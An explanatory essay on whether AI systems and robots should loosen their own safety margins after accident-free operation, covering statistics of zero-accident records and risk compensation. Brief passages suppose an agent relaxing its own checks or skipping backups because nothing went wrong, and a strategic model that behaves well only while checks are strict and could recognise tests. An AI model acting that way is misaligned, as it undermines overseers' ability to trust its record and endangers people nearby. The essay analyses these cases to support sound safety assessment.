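# Should an AI system be allowed to loosen its own safety margins from experience?

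## What a safety margin is and how a system can loosen its own

A safety margin is the distance that a system keeps between its normal operation and the point where harm begins. Bridges, reactors, cars and industrial robots all have margins, which people have traditionally set and changed. Software that learns from its own use can also change them. A robot can log thousands of encounters with people on foot, a chatbot can keep notes on which requests led to trouble, and either may end up acting closer to the point of harm than its designers first allowed. Any change with that effect is a loosening, and a change in the other direction is a tightening. The usual reason for loosening is uneventful operation, a period of use in which nobody recorded any harm, but an unsafe system can also go through such a period by luck.

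### Margins, thresholds, refusal boundaries and risk estimates

A familiar safety margin is the gap a driver leaves behind the car in front. Under the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, British drivers on fast roads should leave at least two seconds, at least twice that in the wet, and up to ten times as much on ice. The gap is not needed on most journeys, but it matters when the car ahead brakes hard. It also covers things the driver doesn't know about, such as a worn tyre or a patch of oil.

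Nuclear engineers use the same idea but have had more trouble defining the word. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Definition of Generalized Concepts of Safety Margins* (2005), by a working group on reactor safety, calls it "a fuzzy term". People agree that a margin is a distance between two values but disagree about which two. The group divided the distance at the regulator's limit. One part runs from the plant's actual behaviour to the limit, and the other runs from the limit to the point where a protective barrier fails.

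A threshold is a limit at which a system stops, slows, refuses or hands over to a person. A lift, for example, will not move when its load passes a set weight, though its cables would hold a good deal more. Robots that work beside people often have two thresholds. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes factory cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed while the warning field is clear. It slows in proportion as a person crosses that field, moving at half speed when they are halfway across, and stops when they reach the inner boundary. Moving either boundary inwards lets a person come closer to a moving arm.

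Language models, the programs behind chatbots, instead have a refusal boundary, the line between requests a model carries out and those it declines. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) illustrates it with two questions, "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" A good model declines the first and answers the second. Nobody can measure this boundary as they would a physical distance, so a small shift in it is harder to notice than a small shift in a robot's stopping distance.

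A risk estimate is a system's own figure for how likely or how bad a harm is, such as a flood service's 10% chance that the river will top its bank tomorrow. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical case from warehouse picking, in which one robot model makes 12 unsafe actions in 1,000 trials with people present (1.2%) and another makes 2 (0.2%). Because a limited number of trials leaves the true rates uncertain, the survey compares the upper end of each plausible range, 1.91% and 0.60%, with a limit of 1%. A system can come to take more risk either by lowering its estimate or by raising the limit.

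### Systems that learn from use

A language-model agent is a language model with tools that let it act as well as answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Agent memory is the notes that an agent carries from one task to the next. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant without memory that retries on Monday the same fix that crashed the program on Friday.

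Memory can change how an agent behaves while its underlying language model stays the same. Several of the agents in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) work this way, with a fixed model and a growing file of experience. An inspector who tested only the model would miss any risks the agent had learned to take from the file. The agent's safety margin tightens if the file records that a deletion without a backup went badly, and loosens if it records that skipping the backup saved ten minutes and caused no trouble.

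Reinforcement learning usually alters the program itself. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. If the reward adds points for deliveries and subtracts points for collisions, deliveries mainly shape the program's behaviour during a long run without collisions.

### Three changes to a warehouse robot

Take a mobile robot that carries shelves through a warehouse where people pick orders. It travels at 1.0 m/s and keeps 2.0 m from anyone on foot. After months without an accident it could keep 1.5 m, stop less often and work faster. The robot is imaginary, but engineers have a standard sum for the distance that such a machine needs:

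S = h × (r + s) + v × r + b + u

Here S is the required distance. A person walking at speed h keeps approaching during the robot's reaction time r and stopping time s. The robot, moving at speed v, covers v × r before the brakes act and a further distance b while braking. The last term, u, allows for a reaching arm and for errors in sensing and position. Yang and colleagues give an example with a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a robot speed of 1.0 m/s, a reaction time of 0.2 s, braking at 2.0 m/s² and an allowance of 0.33 m, which makes the required distance 1.90 m. If the warehouse robot has those figures, its 2.0 m is ten centimetres more than it needs.

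The distance can shrink while the rule stays fixed. If the robot slows to 0.5 m/s, it needs less time and distance to stop, and the same calculation gives about 1.21 m. The distance grows again when the robot speeds up. Drivers make the same kind of adjustment when they drop back on a wet road. The factory robot in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) does it ten times a second, with a stop zone around each part of its arm that grows as the part speeds up and shrinks as it slows. This isn't really loosening, because although the slower robot comes closer, the distance at which harm begins has also shrunk.

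Re-estimation keeps the same calculation but changes one of its inputs. Suppose the robot's log of several thousand stops indicates that it brakes at 3.2 m/s² rather than 2.0. With that figure, the required distance at full speed falls to about 1.51 m, very nearly the 1.5 m that the warehouse manager would like. If the new figure is right, the old distance was larger than the rule required. But if the log comes mostly from dry floors and light loads, the new distance will be too short when the floor is wet or the load is heavy. For this reason, Yang and colleagues use a validated lower bound for braking and warn against treating operational measurements as exact values in the calculation.

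Forbidding re-estimation for that reason would be a mistake, because brakes wear and sensors get dirty. In the same worked case, Yang and colleagues lengthen the reaction time by 60 ms, weaken braking to 1.2 m/s² and raise the uncertainty allowance by 0.10 m. The required distance rises from 1.90 m to about 2.86 m, with the weaker brakes accounting for 0.70 m of the increase. A robot 2.0 m from a person is then about 0.86 m too close, but it would still pass a check against the original 1.90 m.

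A rule change alters what the rule protects against, or how much harm the system accepts. In the crudest case, the robot stops calculating the distance it needs and assumes that 1.5 m is enough because nobody was harmed at 2.0 m. Brakes, reaction time and walking speed have not changed, only the length of the record. A robot could also raise its target risk, the rate of harm it accepts and aims for, from one collision in a million hours to one in a hundred thousand.

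Some rule changes look like re-estimation. Suppose that, in the log, staff near the robot mostly walk at about 1.0 m/s. Using that figure instead of 1.6 m/s brings the sum to 1.48 m, which looks like another correction from data. But as Bajrami and colleagues explain, 1.6 m/s is the worst-case walking speed from ISO 13855, the international standard for placing machine safeguards, not an estimate of how these particular people walk. Replacing it with a typical speed removes protection from the person who hurries round a corner, whom the number was meant to protect. To classify a change correctly, a system needs to know what the old number was for, and it may have no way to tell from the number alone.

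The same distinction applies to a language model, though less neatly. If an operator tells a medical chatbot to discuss drug doses only with hospital staff, the chatbot can answer one person and decline another without changing its rule. A model that gets better at recognising harmless questions has improved an estimate, but an agent that used to decline certain requests and begins to carry them out because the last few caused no complaint has changed the rule.

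The figures from one real robot cell are close to the warehouse figures. At two industrial partners, Bajrami and colleagues used a camera to record where people walked over several shifts, then counted the stops that each of a set of possible protective fields would have caused. In one cell, the proposed protective distance fell from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, which still met the separation requirement. Average output across the two cells rose by 9% over the test period, though two cells are a small sample. The recorded movements were used only to choose the permissible field that would waste the least time. To be permissible, each field had to satisfy a version of the sum above, with a lower speed or harder braking where the field was smaller. The camera system could not change the robot's settings, and a safety engineer reviewed its proposal.

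### What too much caution costs

The 9% helps show why anyone would want a smaller gap between people and machines. A large protective field detects passers-by who aren't working with the robot, and each detection means lost time while the robot stops and restarts. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, safety monitoring added 11% to total production time compared with an uninterrupted run, even though the zone already adjusted to speed. Bajrami and colleagues also cite a survey of German firms that install robot systems, in which 75% of respondents said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve.

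Excess caution makes language models less useful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, and is refused because the sentence contains the word "kill". Researchers call this over-refusal, and stronger safety training can make it worse. It can be reduced without loosening the safety boundary. Kim and Kim examined the parts of the refusals that developers use as training examples and found that the stock apology taught models to react to surface wording. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level. Their models became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not more willing to accept harmful ones, although either change would lower the number of refusals.

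Caution can also reduce safety. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that in industrial work, operating close to a boundary people know and can see may be safer than demanding excessive margins, which tend to erode under pressure in unpredictable ways. He reasoned from accident histories and did not measure the effect. The psychologist James Reason supported the mechanism in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), writing that a significant number of accidents begin when operators disable a defence, knowingly or not, for what seems at the time a sensible purpose. A warehouse robot that halts every few minutes for no visible reason gives its operators a reason to disable its safety margin, and they would be safer with a working margin of 1.5 m than with a 2.0 m margin that somebody has switched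 off.

### Why errors of boldness stay hidden

These are good reasons to loosen some margins. The danger is that a margin that is too small is harder to notice than one that is too large. If 2.0 m is more than the robot needs, the excess causes stops, delays and complaints every day, which a manager can count. Those figures improve when the margin is cut to 1.5 m, even if that is too short. With the original braking and walking speeds, a robot at full speed and 1.5 m from a person is 0.40 m short of the required distance, but nothing happens unless the person walks straight at it. Even then, the person may jump back. That is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, and unless somebody reports it, the log will look the same as for a normal shift.

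Reason described the same imbalance in whole organisations. Information about production arrives quickly, is easy to interpret and brings rewards to those who act on it. Information about safety is mostly negative, intermittent and often misleading, and it may compel attention only after a major accident or a string of smaller ones. *Achieving a safe culture* takes up the organisational theorist Karl Weick's description of safety as a "dynamic non-event" and adds that people tend to take non-events for granted. A learning algorithm receives similarly uneven evidence, even though it doesn't get bored or complacent. If its score counts time saved every hour and injuries almost never, the score will favour the shorter distance for a long time before any evidence contradicts it.

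Layers of protection make it even harder to notice that a margin is too small. Rasmussen pointed out that where several defences guard against one accident, breaching a single one has no immediate visible effect, so under steady pressure to save cost all of them are likely to decay together. The warehouse robot may have a bumper that cuts the motor on contact, and the staff around it may have learnt to step aside, both of which will hide a distance that is too short. Small changes can also add up. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency began its work on margins because successive modifications to a plant could reduce its original margins while it still met every regulatory requirement.

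For language models, the imbalance is in which errors users report. A user who meets a needless refusal notices at once and often complains, but a user who wanted help with something harmful and got it has no reason to. A developer who tuned the boundary on complaints alone would therefore hear almost entirely about needless refusals. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, examines needless refusals and harmful compliance together, since a model can reduce one by committing more of the other.

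Not everyone is inclined to loosen safety margins. Bajrami and colleagues found their partner companies reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed acceptance testing, because any change required a new risk assessment and the gain in output was not enough by itself to win over further customers. The reassessment is an immediate, visible drawback of loosening a margin, which otherwise has very few, but a robot that changes its own threshold overnight doesn't go through it.

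## How much a record without accidents proves

Operating without accidents is some evidence of safety, and statisticians can calculate how low an accident rate it supports. The result applies only to the safety margin in force while the record accumulated.

### The rule of three

Suppose that the warehouse robot has some unknown probability p of injuring a person on any one shift. Suppose also that p never changes and that what happens on one shift has no effect on the next. The chance of one quiet shift is 1 − p, and the chance of n quiet shifts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the accident rate is the value of p at which a run that long would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

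(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have operated on more than 30 patients without a disastrous complication.

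After 1,000 shifts without an injury, the upper bound on the injury rate is 0.3% per shift. At a site that runs three shifts a day, that rate would mean about three injuries a year. If the manager will tolerate only one injury in a million shifts, the robot needs about three million shifts without an injury, which would take about 2,700 years at the same site. A thousand identical robots could complete them in under three years, if they all worked in the same conditions.

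The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It is easily misread as the probability that the true rate lies below the bound. A run without accidents also does little to distinguish a safe machine from a very safe one. A robot that injures someone once in a million shifts has a 99.9% chance of completing 1,000 shifts without an injury, and a robot a hundred times as dangerous still has a 90% chance.

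### What was known beforehand

To get an actual probability for the accident rate, an assessor needs Bayesian statistics. The assessor starts with a prior, a distribution that states how plausible each possible rate seemed before the robot ran, and updates it with the record. The uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After n quiet shifts, each rate p keeps a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average rate is

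∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This average is also the probability of an accident on the next shift. For 1,000 quiet shifts it is about 0.1%, and the 95% bound is about 3/(n + 1), practically the same as before.

The uniform prior is implausible, however. It gives even odds that the robot injures someone on more than half of its shifts, and nobody would deploy a robot that dangerous. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, showed how much the choice of prior matters, using the example of a new X-ray dye that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk, twelve times the known risk of the old dye. They also tried a prior centred on the old dye's 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%. The upper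 bound fell to 0.11%, and the probability of a reaction in the next patient to 0.022%. Several standard priors meant to express ignorance also gave different bounds, from 1.8% down to almost zero, so there is no neutral prior to use when there are no accidents to count.

A high estimate of an error rate can be less cautious than a lower one. One of the paper's authors had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-alarm rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Using the lower average from an informed prior gave 5.3%. The supposedly conservative bound made her positive result easier to dismiss, and it could do the same for an alarm from a robot's person detector.

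### Testing for very rare failures

The gap between a feasible test and a strict requirement can be enormous. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, took up the demand that critical systems on airliners fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. The figure is less extravagant than it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure. They then asked what an observer with no prior belief could conclude from t₀ hours without a failure. The probability of surviving a further t hours is

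t₀ / (t₀ + t)

which is one half when t equals t₀. A thousand quiet hours therefore give even odds of another thousand. Even odds of a billion would take a billion hours of watching, or about 114,000 years on one machine.

A strong prior belief shortens the test needed, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer tests a system for 1,000 hours without a failure and wants even odds that it will run for a million hours without one. That observer more or less has to believe in the million hours from the start. The calculation assumes a constant failure rate and a test that matches real use. For software the match is hard to establish, because engineers have no good way of measuring how much more one environment stresses a program than another.

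Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at the paper after twenty years, that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate varies with the system and the evidence. They denied that the paper had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, as some readers had thought. By then, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt about such tests is whether the simulator and the program that marks each run as a pass or a failure are correct.

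Self-driving cars raise the same difficulty. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the calculation behind the rule of three to American roads, where there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than this, a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. Reported injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so the same test would take only 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. These figures are minimums because they assume that the fleet has none of the events being counted. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, and showing a 5% improvement would take 215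 billion.

A bigger fleet of ten thousand cars, driven in the same way, would cover 275 million miles in about seven weeks and 11 billion in five years. But the calculation counts every mile as a test of the same car in the same conditions, and developers keep changing the software. The human benchmark also changes, and Kalra and Paddock note that it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

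### How far past safe operation extends confidence

Before a company starts road tests, its engineers have reviewed the car's design, run simulations and checked the emergency systems, so they already know something about whether it is safe. It is hard to turn that knowledge into a prior without inventing detail. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only what the evidence can justify. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable answer.

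In the simplest version, the assessor has confidence θ that the accident rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and wants to show that it is no higher than a less demanding limit p. The least favourable case is the one in which good and bad systems are hardest to tell apart. A good system then only just meets the goal, and a bad one only just exceeds the limit. After n quiet trials, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

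θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million fatality-free miles to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as they are. One who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million, well above Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. For the warehouse robot, suppose the limit is one injury in 1,000 shifts and the goal is one in 100,000. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the robot meets the goal needs about 750 injury-free shifts to be 95% confident that it meets the limit, and one who starts out 10% confident needs about 5,200. The rule of three gives 3,000. No number of injury-free shifts can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it.

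A manager may care less about the accident rate than about getting through the next year without an accident. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much future operation a record without accidents can support, starting from the assessor's confidence that the design has no dangerous fault. The table applies the paper's results to 1,000 shifts without an accident, where the manager wants 95% confidence that no accident will happen.

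| Prior confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Further shifts covered |
|---|---|
| 7% | 40 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 82% | 1,000 |
| 92% | 5,000 |
| 93% | 10,000 |

A record without accidents lets someone who began with even odds cover only a fifth as much further operation as has already gone well. Starting at 92% raises that to five times as much, but the record then adds only three percentage points of confidence. A growing fleet also uses up its allowance faster. At that five-to-one ratio, a year without accidents covers five more years for a fleet of constant size, but only about 17 months for one that has added vehicles at a steady rate from the start.

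The warehouse robot is close to the case Bishop and colleagues consider most favourable, a few vehicles doing simple, well-understood work on a closed site. Even there, one accident removes all the confidence their method has built up. Prior confidence can also be badly misplaced. They recall that the first control software of the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it, though its makers had thought it fit to fly. Their later paper, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments for High Dependability* (2024), gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of safety assessments that went badly wrong.

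These calculations all assume that the trials are independent, that each has the same chance of an accident, and that neither the system nor its use changes between the past and the future. Independence is often a close enough approximation when accidents are rare. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes this assumption by letting the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous run failed. The assumption that the system stays the same is harder to justify here, since loosening a margin changes the system.

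### A record made under the old margin

A picker trips over a pallet and lurches 1.7 m towards a robot before the robot can stop. The robot was keeping a distance of 2.0 m, so it misses the picker by 30 cm. At 1.5 m, it would have hit the picker. The accident log has no entry for this, and an algorithm that reduces the safety distance after enough shifts without an accident would count this shift as one of them.

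To put this more exactly, let D be the greatest distance by which anyone closes in on the robot during a shift before it stops. At a margin of 2.0 m there is an accident when D is more than 2.0 m. At 1.5 m the accident rate is

P(D > 1.5) = P(D > 2.0) + P(1.5 < D ≤ 2.0)

A thousand shifts without an accident put an upper bound of 0.3% on the first term on the right, but no bound on the second, because the accident log doesn't record lurches of between 1.5 m and 2.0 m. If one happens every 50 shifts, about 20 happened during those thousand shifts, and the accident rate at the new margin will be at least 2%. That is nearly seven times the 0.3% bound the manager got from the rule of three.

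The international standard for safety-related electronics, IEC 61508, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too strict, since a small change rarely makes an old record worthless. For example, if a system gains an extra, independent safety monitor, every situation that makes the new system fail would also have made the old one fail. The new failure rate should therefore be no higher, and the old record can count as evidence for the new system. The reverse is true when a margin is loosened from 2.0 m to 1.5 m. Every lurch that causes an accident at 2.0 m also causes one at 1.5 m, and so do some lurches that would be harmless at 2.0 m. A good record at 2.0 m therefore cannot by itself show that 1.5 m is safe, although a good record at 1.5 m would be evidence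 for 2.0 m.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much testing a new version needs when the assessor is only fairly sure that it is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without an accident, enough to establish that it is as safe as a human driver. If the new version is certainly no worse, it needs no further testing. With 99% confidence that it is no worse, it needs 19 million miles of its own, and with 80% confidence it needs 170 million. At 10% confidence or less, the method guarantees nothing, however long either record is. If only a robot's margin has changed, "no worse" would mean that nobody ever lurches when they are between 1.5 m and 2.0 m from the robot, and an assessor would need separate grounds for believing that.

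A very long record can count against the new version. In the 80% case, extra accident-free miles in the old car at first reduce the testing the new one needs, but later increase it. An extremely long clean record suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe, which leaves more room for the new version to be worse and fall short of the limit, a possibility the assessor never ruled out. In the warehouse, a spotless record at 2.0 m may mean that the 2.0 m margin was preventing accidents.

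### Conditions, missing hazards and strategic good behaviour

A record can mislead even if nobody changes the margin. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer's operation to predict a winter's. Likewise, braking figures logged on dry floors shouldn't be used to predict braking on wet ones. In both cases, a larger sample from the same conditions doesn't help.

Some hazards may have arisen rarely or never. Suppose that in 1,000 shifts people walked straight at the robot only 12 times, and it stopped correctly each time. That makes 12 trials for this hazard, and solving (1 − p)¹² = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 22% on the chance that the robot fails to stop. If the building has never had an evacuation, there have been no trials with a running crowd, and the record places no limit on the chance of failure. Engineers who assess shutdown systems for reactors often face this problem, because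 a reactor can run for years without needing an emergency shutdown. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the suitable measure for such a system is its probability of failure on demand, so years in which nobody needed it are not trials.

Good behaviour may depend on the margin. Suppose an AI agent relaxes its checks for any user whose requests have all been harmless. One user in 100 is an attacker who will send nothing harmful until the checks relax. The rest are honest, but each of their requests has a one-in-1,000 chance of being harmful by accident. After 1,000 requests each, every attacker has a clean record, but only 37% of the honest users do. Among users with clean records, the share of attackers has risen from 1% to 2.7%.

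The same problem arises if the system under test behaves strategically. A model that behaves well only while the checks are strict will produce the same record under strict checks as a model that would behave well anyway. Because the record is equally likely with either model, by Bayes' theorem it doesn't change the odds between them, however many trials it covers. An assessor would need other evidence, such as trials in which the checks appear to be relaxed while a hidden safeguard remains in place. Those trials wouldn't distinguish the two models either if the strategic one could recognise them.

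### Better evidence than a count of quiet shifts

The simplest improvement is to log clearances, the smallest distance left between the robot and a person in each encounter. The log then shows the picker's stumble as 0.3 m, even though the shift had no accident. A manager considering a 1.5 m margin can use the log to count the shifts with a lurch of more than 1.5 m. If there were none in 1,000 shifts, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% per shift for the proposed margin. If there were three, the best estimate is 0.3% per shift, but the 95% upper bound is nearly 0.8%.

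This is valid only if the sensors detect every close encounter, including those behind a rack, and measure each one accurately. The robot must also have moved as fast and braked as hard as it will at the new distance. The staff must keep walking as they did before, which is doubtful because people who get used to a closer robot may give it less room.

Near misses are useful statistically because they are more common than accidents. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, testing the crash rate with a crash-free record takes less than a hundredth of the miles needed to test the death rate with a death-free one. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, expect companies to decide on deployment before they have driven enough miles to be confident about accident rates. They would accept less confidence at deployment in return for stricter monitoring of safety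 indicators on the road afterwards.

However, estimating an accident rate from near misses requires knowing how often a near miss becomes an accident. Fifty near misses a year mean an injury every two years if one in 100 leads to injury, but every twenty years if one in 1,000 does. Bishop and colleagues describe this link as a major concern for self-driving cars, and Zhao and colleagues reject safety claims that merely extend the trend in how often human drivers take over. A falling count can mean that the robot has become safer or that staff have stopped reporting near misses, perhaps because they take each one as proof that the defences work. Logging near misses automatically removes much of that doubt.

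For hazards that seldom arise, the log should record how many times each one occurred, such as a person walking into the robot's path or a wet floor, and how the robot responded. The assessor can then calculate an upper bound on the robot's chance of failure for each hazard and multiply it by how often the hazard is likely to occur. The recorded encounters have to be about as difficult as future ones, though. The robot's responses to twelve people walking slowly towards it are weak evidence of how it will respond to someone running. Staged tests can supply the missing cases if they are realistic.

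When even the near misses stop short of the proposed margin, engineers can use extreme-value statistics, the method by which hydrologists estimate floods larger than any on record. They choose a fairly high level u and study only the events beyond it. Under broad conditions, the sizes of those excesses approximately follow a standard family of curves, so that

P(D > u + y) ≈ r × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

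where r is the share of shifts with an event beyond u, σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ sets how slowly large ones die away. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes r × e^(−y/σ).

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 shifts had a lurch of more than 1.0 m, and these lurches exceeded that distance by an average of 0.15 m. With ξ at zero, the estimated accident rate is about 1 in 20,000 shifts at a margin of 2.0 m and 1 in 700 at 1.5 m. Cutting the margin by a quarter therefore multiplies the estimated risk by 28, and a log of 1,000 shifts without an accident is what one would expect at 2.0 m. If ξ is 0.2, with the same average excess, the estimates become about 1 in 3,400 and 1 in 500. The estimates for the two values of ξ are nearly the same at 1.5 m, which is close to most of the data, but differ almost sixfold at 2.0 m. Forty events are too few to choose between them with any confidence.

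Extreme-value estimates also require small and large events to have the same kind of cause. Stumbles of 1.1 m may help predict stumbles of 1.6 m, but not falls from a ladder. The events should also be independent, and 40 lurches by one clumsy trainee are not 40 separate pieces of evidence about the workforce. A curve fitted to accidental stumbles also can't predict the behavior of a person or program that is waiting for the margin to shrink.

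After a system loosens its safety margin, the definition of a near miss has to stay the same, or the count will fall simply because the definition changed. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) considers an aircraft that taxis using machine-learned perception, with a safety function that disconnects the perception if the aircraft's position deviates too far. When the operators relax that function to allow a larger deviation, the paper's safety measure still counts failures against the original requirement. In its numerical examples, the estimated risk can rise past the target level before anyone has observed any harm.

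## Risk homeostasis and its evidence

Any forecast based on a record of few or no accidents assumes that the people around the machine will keep behaving as before. Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, disagreed. His theory of risk homeostasis holds that people have a level of risk they accept, called their target risk, and that when something makes them safer they offset the gain by taking more risks. Wilde (1982) concluded in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the population's target risk. If he was right, better brakes and wider roads make people drive faster and leave the number of accidents unchanged. Most of the evidence comes from road traffic, and it supports a weaker claim.

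### The thermostat

Wilde explained the theory by comparing a driver to a thermostat in an entry for *Accident Models* (2011), part of the ILO Encyclopaedia on workplace safety.

| Part of the loop | House | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Temperature on the dial | Target risk |
| Reading | Thermometer | Risk that drivers perceive |
| Adjustment | Heating or cooling | Bolder or more careful driving |
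| Result | Room temperature | Accident rate |
| Delay | Time the room takes to warm | Time people take to notice a change in accidents |

Suppose every car gets better brakes. The usual speed and gap now feel safer than drivers need them to, so they go a little faster or follow a little closer. If they overdo it, accidents become more common, and drivers hear about them and take more care until perceived risk matches the target again.

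In symbols, let B stand for how boldly people drive and k for the accidents per hour that each unit of boldness brings. Drivers settle where

k × B = T

and T is the target. Brakes that halve k lead drivers to double B, and accidents per hour go back to T. Slow feedback makes the rate swing above and below the target without moving its average. A biased reading does more damage, and Wilde allowed for it as the one lasting exception. Drivers who perceive only half of the true risk will settle at twice their target and stay there.

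Drivers set their target level of risk by weighing what they gain and lose from risky and careful behaviour, such as time saved, fines and insurance discounts. Wilde therefore wanted to change those incentives, and he favoured rewards for accident-free work. He conceded that workers under such schemes report fewer of their minor accidents, which makes the accident record less reliable.

Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right in 1967 is the standard illustration of the loop. The literature review *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) reports that deaths and injuries fell sharply at once and returned to their earlier level within a year. On Wilde's account, drivers expected danger and took great care, then loosened their safety margins when they found the roads less dangerous than they had feared. But the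 same pattern would appear if people are simply careful while anything is new, so Sweden is better evidence that caution responds to experience than that it returns to a fixed target.

One driver's own experience is a poor guide to the risk. At the American death rate for 2013, somebody who drives 13,000 miles a year would drive for about 7,000 years, on average, before a fatal crash. *Assessing Willingness to Engage in Risky Driving Behaviour Using Naturalistic Driving Footage* suggests that young drivers who take risks without crashing or being penalised may learn that such driving is acceptable. In Wilde's loop, drivers correct their behaviour in response to the accident rate of the whole population, so the correction depends on other people having already crashed.

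### Full return and partial offset

Risk compensation is the more modest claim that people give back some of a safety gain. The two claims differ in the size of a fraction:

offset = 1 − (actual reduction in harm ÷ reduction expected if nobody changes behaviour)

If engineers expect new brakes to prevent 20% of accidents and they prevent only 15%, a quarter of the expected benefit is lost, so the offset is 0.25. Risk homeostasis predicts a long-run offset of 1 for every measure that doesn't change people's target level of risk. Risk compensation is consistent with any offset above zero. An offset above 1 means the measure has increased accidents.

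The American economist Sam Peltzman had already proposed a version without a set point. In his model, drivers accept some risk of death in exchange for "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and saved time. A safety device reduces the risk that comes with a given intensity, so they drive more intensely. How much of the extra safety they keep depends on their tastes, and Vrolix points out that the model doesn't predict the amount. The model does suggest that other road users may be put at greater risk, since a seat belt protects the driver who speeds up but not the cyclist beside the car.

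### Taxis with better brakes

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels from locking, so a driver can steer while braking hard. In the early 1980s they had done well in tests but were still uncommon, which made them a good subject for an experiment. Aschenbrenner and Biehl, in *Improved safety through improved technical measures* (1994), randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with and without anti-lock brakes. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

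The cabs with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, but the difference could have been due to chance. Vrolix reports that their drivers also went faster, cornered more sharply, kept to their lanes less precisely and were more often in situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. Another year of records from the same company again showed no overall difference, but the cabs with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where such brakes should help most.

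Random assignment in the Munich study makes it unlikely that reckless drivers happened to get the better brakes, and few studies in this field have that advantage. Equal accident rates don't prove that bolder driving cancelled the benefit, because brakes can prevent some crashes and cause others. In an American study that Vrolix summarises, Evans and Gerrish found that on wet roads cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead, but their risk of being hit from behind rose by 30%. A car that stops quickly can be hit by one that can't, even when both drivers are careful. The Munich study's observations of driving style are therefore better evidence of bolder driving than its accident rates, although they came two years or more after the first accident counts.

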